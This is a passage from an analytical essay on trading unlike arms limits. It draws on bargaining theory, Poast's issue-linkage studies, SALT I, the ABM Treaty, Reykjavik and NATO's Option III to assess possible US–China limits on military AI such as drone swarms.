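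Competition over AI is not purely zero-sum. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent system. It concludes that all states have a reason to spread solutions to that problem, much as the United States shared information during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Missile tracking also involves a shared interest, because A would suffer too if B felt it had to use its missiles early or lose them. A limit on tracking could therefore help B more than it hurts A.

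Others put more weight on competition between states. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this concern in a formula much like the one above, where a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. A state that slows down alone to make its AI safer becomes less secure if its rival carries on, so both put too little effort into safety.

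That result applies to states acting separately. Under the same formula, rivalry can also make a trade more attractive, because the more a state fears its rival's capability, the more it gains when the rival accepts a limit. Some of the 6 that A would gain from a limit on B's swarms comes from facing a weaker B, so if A then adds a large *k* for the rivalry in general, it may be counting the same fear twice.

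What governments will agree to also depends on how far they see the contest as zero-sum. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI as a zero-sum race leads governments to endorse "responsible AI" in public while postponing or weakening real constraints. But this view is more reasonable for some restraints than for others. A cap on training compute would affect a country's economy and most of its armed forces, so a government might well set *k* close to 1. A promise by A not to track B's nuclear missiles is much narrower. It might make B bolder in a crisis, but it would not give B a new way to attack A.

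Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) helps explain what *k* represents. Fearon argues that relative gains prevent cooperation only when states can neither credibly promise not to use their gains to threaten each other later nor divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance between them. The underlying problem is distrust of the rival's future behaviour rather than a simple wish to be ahead. The threat of retaliation may not solve this problem, because by the time the rival breaks its word it may be too strong to punish.

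Fearon doubts that this happens often in trade. Studies of trade disputes among the United States, Europe and Japan showed governments bargaining hard for an advantage, but gave little evidence that they feared military threats or economic extortion by their partners. This offers little reassurance about military AI, where governments negotiate because they fear a stronger rival. It does suggest that a bargain has a better chance if neither side can use what it gains to attack the other or to escape the agreement later.

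### Why a long future can delay agreement

Even if a deal would benefit both states, they have to agree on its terms. Before Fearon, many scholars of cooperation focused on cheating and argued that states keep agreements when they expect to deal with each other for a long time and can retaliate. Fearon accepted this but pointed out that several agreements are nearly always possible, and that each state prefers a different one.

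Fearon's model has two phases. In the bargaining phase, two states choose between two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out for the deal it prefers, and both are worse off without an agreement until one gives in. In the enforcement phase, each state can keep the agreement or cheat, and a state that cheats gains until the other notices and responds.

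A state has a long *shadow of the future* if it values later years almost as much as the present one. This makes an agreement easier to enforce, because the state has more to lose from retaliation. But it also makes an agreement harder to reach. Better terms are worth more if they will last for decades, and a year's delay matters less, so both states have more reason to hold out.

The model gives a formula for the average delay when neither side concedes at once:

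average delay = (*x* − *y*) ÷ (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

Here *x* and *y* are what one state would receive each year under its better and worse deals, while the other state would receive 1 − *x* or 1 − *y*. The yearly costs of having no agreement are *c*₁ and *c*₂, and *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future. In Fearon's illustration, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more to a state than the worse one, and *r* is 10 per cent a year. The average delay is then one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63 per cent. If *r* falls to 5 per cent, the average delay doubles to two years and the first-year chance drops to about 39 per cent. These figures describe the model's slowest outcome, so real talks might go faster.

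Fearon finds this kind of waiting in the early Cold War. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production indefinitely. He concluded that this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up without getting much in return. The arms race was expensive, but Dulles expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first.

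Washington and Beijing could each believe that time is on their side in AI. American officials can point to a large lead in chips, and Chinese officials can expect that lead to shrink as their own industry grows. If both believe this, both will wait, even when a deal today would be better for each than no deal. The state that suffers less without an agreement can also wait longer, and in Fearon's model it is more likely to get the terms it wants.

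A short agreement might reduce this problem. Fearon shows that when the benefits of cooperation will last only a limited time, states settle sooner because there is less to win by holding out. A two-year limit on drone swarms would be easier to agree on than a permanent one, and rapid changes in AI might make a permanent limit obsolete anyway. But the two governments would soon have to bargain again.

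Fearon's argument could also explain why the American and Chinese promises have been vague so far. States that do not expect to be able to enforce an agreement have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. They may discuss how to monitor an agreement, sign something vague for political reasons or not negotiate at all. The promises from Lima and Shenzhen fit this prediction, but they would look much the same if there were no deal that both governments wanted.

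The connection between a long future and long delays is less certain than the formula implies, because it comes from a model with only two possible deals. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when states can propose any compromise. Linking the two issues creates more possible compromises, since A and B could adjust the tracking limit, the swarm limit or both until neither felt it had lost. They would also have reason to avoid a very uneven deal. Fearon finds that lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, since the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat.

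### Evidence from European alliances

For a long time there was little systematic evidence that issue linkage works. Case studies tend to look at successful negotiations, but the same offers might be just as common in failed ones. To address this, Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, collected new data on failed European alliance talks and combined them with records of signed alliances from the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions database. Poast then looked at whether anyone had offered to include trade terms in the alliance.

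Poast used *matching*, which means comparing talks that included a trade offer with otherwise similar talks that did not. Trade offers made between 1860 and 1945 substantially increased the chance of agreement, by 36 percentage points according to Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. Alliance talks with a 40 per cent chance of success, for example, would have had a 76 per cent chance with a trade offer. The true effect may be smaller, because governments may have been more likely to discuss trade when they already expected the talks to succeed, and matching can only account for differences that the researcher has measured.

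The result also depends on the period. In *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (2013), Poast found that linkage had no positive effect on alliance talks between 1815 and 1859, even though the states involved wanted to be allies. This may be because trade treaties became much more common in Europe after Britain and France signed one in 1860, so an earlier offer of a trade treaty may have been less attractive or less believable.

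Poast also tested whether linkage makes states keep their promises. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013) looks at buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. They are a hard case because their high risk of invasion makes other countries reluctant to commit to defending them. According to Poast's dissertation, buffer states whose alliances included trade terms were invaded and occupied less often than those in other alliances, and their allies were less likely to break the terms opportunistically. Poast concludes there that linkage should be useful in nearly any context.

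That conclusion goes too far for rivals who want to limit each other's weapons. A buffer state is a hard case because its ally may abandon it, but the ally seldom fears it. Allies usually want each other to be strong, so if trade makes one of them richer, the other may see this as a further benefit. In the example, *k* could be zero or even negative for such allies, but it is clearly positive between the United States and China.

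Would-be allies also tend to have a common enemy, so they have a reason to agree before anyone mentions trade. Poast's later book is about how would-be allies argue over war plans. Tongfi Kim, reviewing it for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, added that countries sometimes form alliances for reasons unrelated to security. Rivals have no joint war plan to settle and, in most cases, no friendship to build on.

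The concessions also differ. A country can raise a tariff again if its ally cheats, but one that has given up a weapon may be unable to defend itself. Poast's studies are therefore good evidence that adding an issue can rescue a negotiation between states that already want to cooperate. Cold War talks between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer test for rivals trading one military limit for another.

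## Limits on missiles exchanged for limits on missile defence

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union came closest to trading unlike limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, together known as SALT I, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers.

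Although both countries accepted both limits in SALT I, each limit mostly restrained only one of them. The freeze on launchers mostly restrained the Soviet Union, because the United States had already stopped adding launchers. The treaty on defences mostly restrained the United States, because the Soviet Union had only a small defence around Moscow. The limits on missile tracking and drone swarms in the earlier example would work the same way.

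### What each side wanted

In 1969 the Soviet Union was rapidly adding submarine-launched missiles and land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). American officials worried most about the largest Soviet ICBM, the SS-9, which was powerful enough to threaten American missiles in hardened silos. The United States had stopped at 1,054 ICBMs and was planning a missile defence, Safeguard, with up to 12 sites that would protect silos first and cities later.

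Each government wanted to stop the other's programme and keep its own. According to *Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan's study of Nixon's secret White House recordings, Moscow formally proposed in December 1970 to settle missile defence first and leave offensive weapons for later. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, refused because they saw the Safeguard missile defence system as their main leverage over the Soviet build-up. But some American officials thought a strict limit on defences would be enough by itself, because neither side would then need extra missiles to get through them.

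One side's nationwide defence might stop the few enemy missiles that survived a first strike, so the other side would build more to be sure that some got through. Kissinger likewise told Congress in June 1972 that the ABM Treaty reduced "the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems" (Burr, 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*).

Nixon also had little to lose by giving up Safeguard. The Senate had approved it in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie, and Congress never funded the whole system. In a conversation published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Nixon told Secretary of State William Rogers that without the agreement there "wouldn't be a prayer" of getting another site through Congress, so "we're not really giving anything away". A trade was possible because Moscow valued the concession more than Washington did.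 But the concession was losing value, because if Congress cancelled Safeguard first, Moscow would get the limit without giving anything in return. In early 1971, Nixon asked senators not to let that happen.

The United States also weakened its own bargaining position. In April 1970 it proposed that each side defend only its capital. Burr thinks Kissinger may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have strengthened the White House's case to Congress for more sites. The Soviet delegation, which already had a system around Moscow, quickly showed interest. Congress did not want to pay for one around Washington, so the Americans had to bargain for the right to defend missile silos instead.

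### The compromise of May 1971

Kissinger broke the deadlock in private talks with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He kept the talks secret from the secretaries of state and defence and from Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation. On 9 January 1971 he offered to accept an ABM agreement if Moscow would start no new ICBM launchers and keep negotiating on offensive weapons. By 10 February Dobrynin had confirmed that the Soviet leadership agreed in principle, though it still preferred to limit only defences.

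The two men then argued about timing. In May, Kissinger asked for the word "simultaneously" in the Soviet letter, to make clear that both agreements would be concluded at once. Dobrynin answered that the letter already implied this and that reopening the text in Moscow would cause ill will. Kissinger gave way and recorded the American interpretation in his own memoranda. On 20 May both governments announced that they would concentrate on an ABM agreement that year and, "together with" concluding it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons.

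The order mattered because Safeguard would lose its bargaining value once the two sides had agreed on its limits. Within days of the announcement, the Soviet delegation said it would discuss the missile freeze only after the ABM agreement was complete. Kissinger protested to Dobrynin and told an American ambassador to drag out the separate talks on the status of Berlin, which Moscow was anxious to finish. His ability to delay the Berlin talks helped preserve the link between missiles and defences.

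According to Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation, the United States compromised by accepting a separate ABM agreement, and the Soviet Union by accepting that some limits on offensive weapons had to come with it. Kieninger (2016) quotes this summary in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* but thinks the deal ruled out a better one that would have banned both missile defences and multiple warheads.

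The secrecy also left large questions open until late in the negotiations. On 31 March 1972, less than two months before the summit, Nixon told Kissinger that he was inclined to leave submarine missiles out of the agreement. Kissinger replied that he didn't really want them in either, but couldn't see how to go against the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The arms control expert Michael Krepon quotes the exchange in *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) and calls the negotiations a "train wreck" that still produced historic agreements.

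### The numbers

The launcher figures below come from the official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* (2021). The missile defence figures come from the letter the Department of State (1972) sent to Nixon with both agreements.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers when the freeze began | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
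| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| Missile defence sites | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptors at each site | 100 | 100 |

The Soviet ICBM figure, which Kieninger gives as 1,607, was an American estimate that included launchers still under construction. To exceed its starting number of launchers at sea, a country had to dismantle one older launcher for every new one. The totals therefore stayed at 1,710 for the United States and about 2,360, or 38 per cent more, for the Soviet Union.

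The limits on defence were equal. Each country could protect its capital and one field of ICBM silos, at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that the two sites could not merge into a regional defence. The United States had to abandon a site it had begun to build in Montana. In 1974 the two governments reduced the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States kept a site in North Dakota that Congress soon closed.

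### Why the launcher ceilings were unequal

The Interim Agreement froze the two forces roughly as they stood, and the Soviet force was larger. Equal ceilings at the American level would have required Moscow to scrap hundreds of missiles it had just built. Llewellyn Thompson, a diplomat on the American delegation, had told Nixon in 1970 that the Soviet Union could never agree to that. Ceilings at the Soviet level would have let the United States build more launchers, but it had no programme to do so. In a cable from the Moscow summit, *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger wrote that the agreement "stops nothing on our side that we had planned".

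The United States also had advantages that the ceilings did not count.

- **Bombers.** Nixon said at a press conference that without American bombers he could not have accepted a Soviet lead of about 1,600 to 1,000 in land-based missiles. The recording is in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. The Soviet Union had 195 heavy bombers and tankers in October 1972, according to an American intelligence estimate on The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. The United States had more than 400 heavy bombers.
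- **Forward bases.** American aircraft in Europe and Asia could reach Soviet territory with nuclear weapons. Moscow wanted them to count, and this dispute helped stall the talks in 1970. SALT I left them out. Moscow also declared that if America's NATO allies added submarines it could add some too, which Washington rejected.
- **Warheads.** The United States was putting several on each missile. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated in June 1972 that the American missiles allowed under SALT I carried about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet ones about 3,700.

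These offsets made the bargain reasonable in 1972, but neither government put them in writing. Critics could point to the published launcher numbers, and Senator Henry Jackson soon persuaded Congress to demand equality in later treaties. The offsets could also change while the ceilings stayed fixed, as the American lead in warheads soon did.

### Multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, releases several warheads that fly to different targets. The United States began testing them in 1968. They were a cheap way to add firepower and could overwhelm a missile defence by giving it too many warheads to intercept.

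Missiles with multiple warheads also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker could fire its whole force and destroy only 500 silos. With six, it could use 334 missiles to aim two warheads at every enemy silo and hold 666 missiles in reserve. In a crisis each side would have a reason to fire first, because it could lose its missiles if it waited.

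In June 1969, before the talks began, Smith warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed a plan called Stop Where We Are, which would have frozen launchers and banned MIRVs. One reason was a forecast that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each SS-9 by 1978. With 400 of these missiles it would have 3,200 warheads, far more than Safeguard's few hundred interceptors could stop.

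Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan. He and Kissinger hoped that MIRVs would restore some of the superiority the United States had lost, and the Pentagon argued that it needed them in case Moscow secretly expanded its defences. But Congress wanted a ban, so the administration proposed one in April 1970. It would have prohibited testing and deployment but not production, and it required inspectors on Soviet soil, which Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse. The United States had nearly finished its tests and the Soviet Union had not started, so Moscow could have produced only MIRVs it had never tested. The Soviet counterproposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, with no inspectors. Moscow could then have caught up on testing, while the United States could not have produced the design it had tested.

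Kissinger called a MIRV ban "unobtainable" in his cable. Kieninger shows that the White House did much to make it unobtainable, but also acknowledges that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's plan. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, rightly warned against waiting in 1970, because a ban might never be negotiable once it was separated from the rest of the package.

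In May 1973 Kissinger asked Brezhnev to forgo MIRV tests on land-based missiles while the United States kept the MIRVs it already had. Brezhnev flatly refused, and the Soviet Union started testing MIRVs that summer. In March 1974 Kissinger proposed unlike limits, with more launchers for the Soviet Union and more MIRVed missiles for the United States. Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers of MIRVed missiles, and by then had little reason to accept less. A telephone call that month between Kissinger and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, included the complaint that Washington had "nothing left to offer the Soviets". In November Brezhnev met President Gerald Ford in Vladivostok, and they agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side.

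Nixon had a chance to trade away MIRVs only while the United States had them and the Soviet Union did not. A government that leads in some military use of AI may be in a similar position. Its restraint is worth most to the rival while the lead lasts, which is also when its own officials least want to give up that lead.

A cap on armed drones could also divert competition, as the launcher freeze did. With fewer drones, each side would have more reason to improve the software in them. Those improvements would be harder to limit later than MIRVs, because a country has to flight-test a MIRVed missile where others can watch but can improve targeting software indoors.

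### Unequal lifetimes

The ABM Treaty was to last indefinitely and the Interim Agreement for five years. Washington had good reasons to accept a short freeze. It disliked the unequal ceilings and wanted to replace them with a fuller treaty, and its next missile submarine, Trident, would be ready at about the time the freeze ended. But the Soviet Union could then regain its freedom to build missiles while the United States was still giving up missile defence.

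According to the Department of State, the missile freeze could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did. Neither agreement provided for the treaty to lapse if the freeze did. A promise that the agreements would expire together might have been worth more than concluding them together, an issue Kissinger had fought over for months.

Washington tried to fill the gap with a unilateral statement, to which Moscow had not agreed. On 9 May 1972 Smith declared that if the two sides failed to reach a more complete agreement on offensive weapons within five years, American "supreme interests could be jeopardized", which would be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty.

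Another unilateral statement from that month showed how little such declarations could achieve. The Soviet delegation would not define a "heavy" missile, so the Americans announced that they would treat any ICBM much larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. Kissinger assured Haig that this put Moscow "on notice". But Washington had no agreed rule to invoke when Moscow later replaced many of its SS-11 missiles with the much larger SS-19, which could carry six warheads.

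The five years ran out in October 1977 without a new treaty. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty anyway, and both governments said they would keep observing the expired freeze. That autumn they reviewed the ABM Treaty and agreed that it was working and needed no amendment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Smith's threat was empty because the United States had closed its only site and would have gained almost nothing by leaving.

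President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its documents on the talks. SALT II never entered into force, although the United States had said that its willingness to stay in the ABM Treaty depended on a complete agreement limiting offensive arms.

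### Reykjavik

President Ronald Reagan made missile defence valuable to the United States again. In March 1983 he announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to look for ways to destroy missiles in flight, including from space. The ABM Treaty banned developing and testing space-based defences as well as deploying them.

Reagan's lawyers tried to avoid the ban on development and testing by arguing that it covered only the technology of 1972. They pointed to the treaty's definition of a missile defence as a system for countering missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. They also cited a separate agreed statement, which required the two sides to discuss limits on any future system that worked on "other physical principles", such as lasers. This reading is hard to reconcile with the Department of State's 1972 letter. In it,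 the department explained that the treaty defined a defence by its function, and listed the ban on developing space-based systems without any exception for new technology. Burr notes that Americans who had negotiated the treaty also rejected the lawyers' reading.

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear forces, including the heavy missiles that had worried American officials since the 1960s, and to remove medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both countries to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, and the United States to keep SDI in the laboratory during that time. Like SALT I, the proposal exchanged limits on Soviet missiles for limits on American defences, but the cuts were much deeper. By the second afternoon, the two men were discussing the elimination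 of all nuclear weapons.

Reagan would accept a ten-year promise but would not confine SDI to the laboratory, and the summit ended without an agreement. Nixon had traded away a system he knew Congress would not fund, whereas Reagan believed SDI might one day protect the country and had promised the public not to give it up. Gorbachev feared that a defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Both men thought the laboratory rule would decide whether SDI had a future, so neither saw it as a small concession.

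The failure also shows how a package can block deals both sides want. In February 1987 Gorbachev separated medium-range missiles from the dispute over SDI, and by December he and Reagan had signed the treaty that banned them. In 1989 Moscow stopped making cuts in long-range forces conditional on an SDI agreement, and in 1991 the two governments signed START I, which cut those forces substantially. By then Soviet officials were less afraid of SDI, and their country was less able to afford the arms race. Moscow did declare that an American departure from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for leaving START I, the reverse of Smith's warning in 1972. Neither government acted on its warning.

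### The American withdrawal

According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a summary on the website Atomic Archive, President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, after the six months' notice the treaty required.

Bush's reason for leaving the treaty had little to do with Russia. Burr, writing a month before the announcement, describes an administration that saw Iraq and North Korea as future missile threats and planned tests that the treaty did not allow. It first sought another exchange, in which Russia would accept American missile defences and both countries would cut their nuclear forces. Vladimir Putin still regarded the treaty as a source of stability and would not agree to end it. Washington could build its defences without Russian permission, so it withdrew. No trade with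 Moscow could have protected the United States from a North Korean missile, and a limit on military AI between Washington and Beijing would be open to the same pressure from third countries.

Putin responded that the withdrawal was a mistake but did not threaten Russian security. In May 2002, he and Bush signed a treaty to reduce each side's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. On 14 June, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads (MIRVs) on land-based missiles. START II had never entered into force, so Russia's announcement lifted no existing restriction. But by ending the limit on defences, Washington lost the ban on land-based MIRVs that Smith had wanted in 1969.

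A stronger response came in March 2018, when Putin presented a new heavy missile, a manoeuvring hypersonic glider, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile and underwater drone. He described them as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. This only partly supports the old argument that defences lead rivals to build more weapons. Both arsenals shrank for a decade after 2002, and Russia had to replace its ageing Soviet missiles anyway. Its work on gliders goes back to the 1980s, so the glider may owe as much to SDI as to Bush's policies.

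### Did SALT I slow the race?

Kissinger defended SALT I by arguing that without it Moscow could have gone on deploying SS-9s indefinitely and built about 25 more submarines than the ceiling allowed. He was writing to answer Jackson, so his estimates were not neutral, but later Soviet deployments give them some support. The Soviet Union had 516 submarine launchers in service in October 1972, according to the American intelligence estimate. When the two governments exchanged figures for SALT II in 1979, it had 950, the most that SALT I permitted, and had reduced its ICBM launchers to 1,398. Because it built right up to the submarine limit, it would probably have built more without one. The limit was still generous, allowing 434 more launchers than the Soviet Union had in service when the freeze began.

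Supporters of the ABM Treaty argue that it stopped a race in missile defences before it had properly started. Krepon credits it with removing one cause of the arms race, though other causes remained. Neither country built a nationwide defence in the treaty's 30 years.

Perhaps neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have built a large missile defence even without the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Congress disliked Safeguard, and in 1970 the CIA found that the Soviet Union had cut back its plans for Moscow, probably because a determined attack could overwhelm the system. In *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared for the summit, Kissinger's office expected critics to complain that the United States had kept only "a worthless ICBM defense and useless Washington defense". The argument that the treaty made no difference is much weaker for the 1980s. Reagan wanted a missile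 defence and had money for research, but his officials still felt they had to reinterpret the treaty before they could test what they wanted.

Jackson predicted that SALT I would lead to "an accelerated technological arms race". The competition in warheads supports much of his prediction. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 ICBM warheads a year. At that rate, it would have erased the American lead in Haig's figures in less than five years if the American total had stayed the same. Kissinger had told the Senate that the lead would last throughout the agreement, even if Moscow deployed MIRVs. Some later intelligence projections overestimated the Soviet buildup, with forecasts of as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, about twice the number Moscow deployed.

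The limit on defences did not end the demand for warheads either. Both militaries had come to want MIRVs for destroying missiles in their silos, which a treaty on defences did nothing to prevent. If MIRVs had been mainly for getting through missile defences, both countries should have lost interest once those defences were limited to a few hundred interceptors. Krepon finds that Kissinger was entirely wrong when he predicted in 1970 both that limiting the Soviet system would increase the pressure to curtail American MIRVs and that an agreement would help move spending from military to civilian programmes.

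Jackson was less convincing about the cause of the race in warheads. The United States had finished its main MIRV tests two years before SALT I, and the CIA had seen signs of a Soviet programme in 1969, so the race would almost certainly have happened without the agreement. SALT I may have added to it by giving each side a reason to spend on whatever remained legal. Kissinger himself defended the freeze as a way to slow the Soviet Union while "enabling us to gear up for a major new program". But the two governments could have traded limits on launchers for limits on defences and banned MIRVs as well; Nixon left MIRVs out because he expected the United States to win that part of the race.

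## Nuclear weapons offered for tanks in central Europe

While SALT dealt with missiles that could cross oceans, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over their armies in central Europe. In December 1975 NATO made an offer there that American officials called Option III. The United States would withdraw nuclear weapons from western Europe if the Soviet Union withdrew a tank army from eastern Europe. This offer fits the definition of an unlike exchange better than SALT I, in which both countries agreed to both limits. The Soviet Union rejected it, and four years later the United States decided to withdraw 1,000 warheads anyway.

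### A one-sided opening

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions, which opened on 30 October 1973, covered West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. Both alliances came mainly for reasons other than cutting their forces. In *Meeting of the National Security Council*, a briefing paper for President Ford, Kissinger (1975) recalled that Washington had wanted the talks partly to hold off members of Congress who were demanding that American troops come home. Moscow agreed to the talks because it wanted a separate conference on European security. According to Brady (1981) in *Negotiating European Security*, neither side had a clear strategy.

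NATO proposed that both alliances reduce their ground troops in the area to a common ceiling of about 700,000, in two phases.

| | NATO | Warsaw Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops in 1973, by NATO's count | 777,000 | 925,000 |
| Phase I cut | 29,000 Americans | 68,000 Soviets, with 1,700 tanks |
| Phase II cut | 48,000 | 157,000 |
| Final level | 700,000 | 700,000 |

In the first phase the United States and the Soviet Union would each withdraw about 15 per cent of their own ground troops. The Americans could leave their equipment behind, but the Soviets would have to remove a complete tank army of five divisions. Over both phases the Pact would lose almost three soldiers for every one that NATO lost. According to minutes of the National Security Council (1975), Kissinger said that no Soviet leader could defend such a trade to the Politburo. American officials had assumed from the beginning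 that they would have to add something to their offer.

### Why warheads looked like a good price

They added 1,000 nuclear warheads, 54 F-4 aircraft that could carry them, and 36 launchers for Pershing ballistic missiles. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft) to President*, Ford's national security adviser, Scowcroft, called this a "make-weight" for the unequal cuts in men and tanks, though he accidentally swapped the numbers of aircraft and launchers.

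The United States had about 7,000 warheads in Europe, 5,000 of them in the area under negotiation. The Warsaw Pact had some 16,000 tanks in that area, and Kissinger put the American demand at about 20 per cent of the Soviet tanks. Each side would have given up roughly a fifth of the weapons that worried the other, though the match may be a coincidence.

The tanks worried NATO because Soviet generals planned to attack at high speed without waiting for reinforcements. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, told the council that losing a tank army would force the generals to change that plan. Moscow had tried and failed in SALT to limit American nuclear aircraft in Europe. Option III would have limited some of them for the first time, and the cut would also have capped those that remained. In October 1973 American intelligence agencies forecast that Moscow would first reject NATO's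 terms but would probably later accept somewhat larger troop cuts than the Americans in return for the withdrawal of some nuclear weapons. Their estimate is in the official document collection *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*.

Washington also had little to lose by giving up the warheads. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the council that the military had justified the size of the stockpile on an "indefensible" basis, partly by counting mobile command posts that nobody could locate. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger privately called some of the weapons "junk". He wanted to offer 2,000 warheads and noted that aircraft could bring them back quickly in an emergency. He insisted on a tank army in return because the United States could barely verify a reduction in soldiers.

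The trade required Moscow to want the warheads gone more than it wanted to keep its tanks, but it most wanted a limit on the West German army. Kissinger's paper listed German cuts as an alternative to Option III and rejected them because the allies would object and Washington wanted the Europeans to do more for their own defence. The United States therefore offered nuclear weapons, which it could most easily spare.

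American planning also reduced the value of the offer. In September 1975, State Department officials Hartman and Stern (1975) reported in *The DOD Modernization Program for Tactical Nuclear Forces in Europe* that a Pentagon draft already proposed removing about 2,000 of the 6,951 warheads in Europe, including the 1,000 in Option III. More than 700 of the 6,951 were for an anti-aircraft missile useful only against massed bombers at high altitude, a kind of attack the Pentagon no longer expected. Hartman and Stern warned that Moscow would be less likely to bargain if it knew the weapons would be withdrawn anyway. Nixon had faced the same problem with Safeguard, which he had to trade before Congress cancelled it.

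Washington described the package to its allies in July 1973 but kept it out of the talks for more than two years, at first to save it as leverage and later to wait for SALT to deal with the aircraft. The plan leaked to the newspapers during the delay. Kissinger told the council he did not expect Moscow to accept it. Jan Lodal, a member of the council's staff, wondered in his diary whether Kissinger only wanted an offer on the table to gain time with Congress. The failure of Option III is therefore weaker evidence against unlike exchanges than it seems, because the people who made the offer may not have been trying very hard to close a deal.

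### Why equal withdrawals were unequal

A Soviet division withdrawn from central Europe would move only to the far side of Poland. American territory was 3,200 miles away, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balanced Force Reduction in Europe* (1977), a paper from a conservative think tank hostile to the Soviet position. Soviet tanks could return by rail, but American tanks would have to come by ship. Schlesinger told Ford that the United States could send another 1,500 aircraft to Europe very quickly, but not tanks. British officials complained in 1973 that the American plan did not examine the problem of Soviet troops withdrawing only as far as the western Soviet Union.

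NATO wanted the Americans to leave their equipment behind because soldiers can fly back to Germany in a few days if their tanks are already there. The demand was self-serving, but it partly made up for the distance American troops would have to travel. Option III had a similar logic. Both withdrawals would have been fairly easy to reverse, since the United States could return its warheads by air and the Soviet Union could return its tanks by land.

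West German soldiers were already in their own country, so any cut meant disbanding units and destroying their equipment. A Pentagon analysis of the first Soviet proposal, which called for equal percentage cuts, found that West Germany would have to disband 75,000 men, while the Soviet troops would leave eastern Europe but stay in the army.

Distance would matter in the same way for a regional limit on military AI. If the United States and China each withdrew 1,000 armed drones from the area around Taiwan, China could bring its drones back from inland bases within hours, while many American drones would have to cross the Pacific. The United States would probably want China to destroy its drones rather than withdraw them. Distance would not matter for a limit on software, which either side could reinstall anywhere.

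### The Soviet counterproposal

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Kissinger in Moscow in January 1976 that he welcomed the nuclear cuts, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976). But he objected that NATO would make them only if the Soviet Union accepted its whole scheme, including the common ceiling. He proposed small, equal percentage cuts instead, which Kissinger doubted the West would accept quickly.

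Soviet negotiators presented the details in Vienna on 17 February. Scowcroft summarised them for Ford:

- The two superpowers would make the first cuts, equal to 2 or 3 per cent of all the forces in their alliances. At 2 per cent, 20,000 Americans and 23,000 Soviets would leave. At 3 per cent, the figures would be 30,000 and 35,000.
- Each would also withdraw 300 tanks, 54 nuclear-capable aircraft, 36 air defence launchers and an unspecified number of ballistic missile launchers, along with their warheads.
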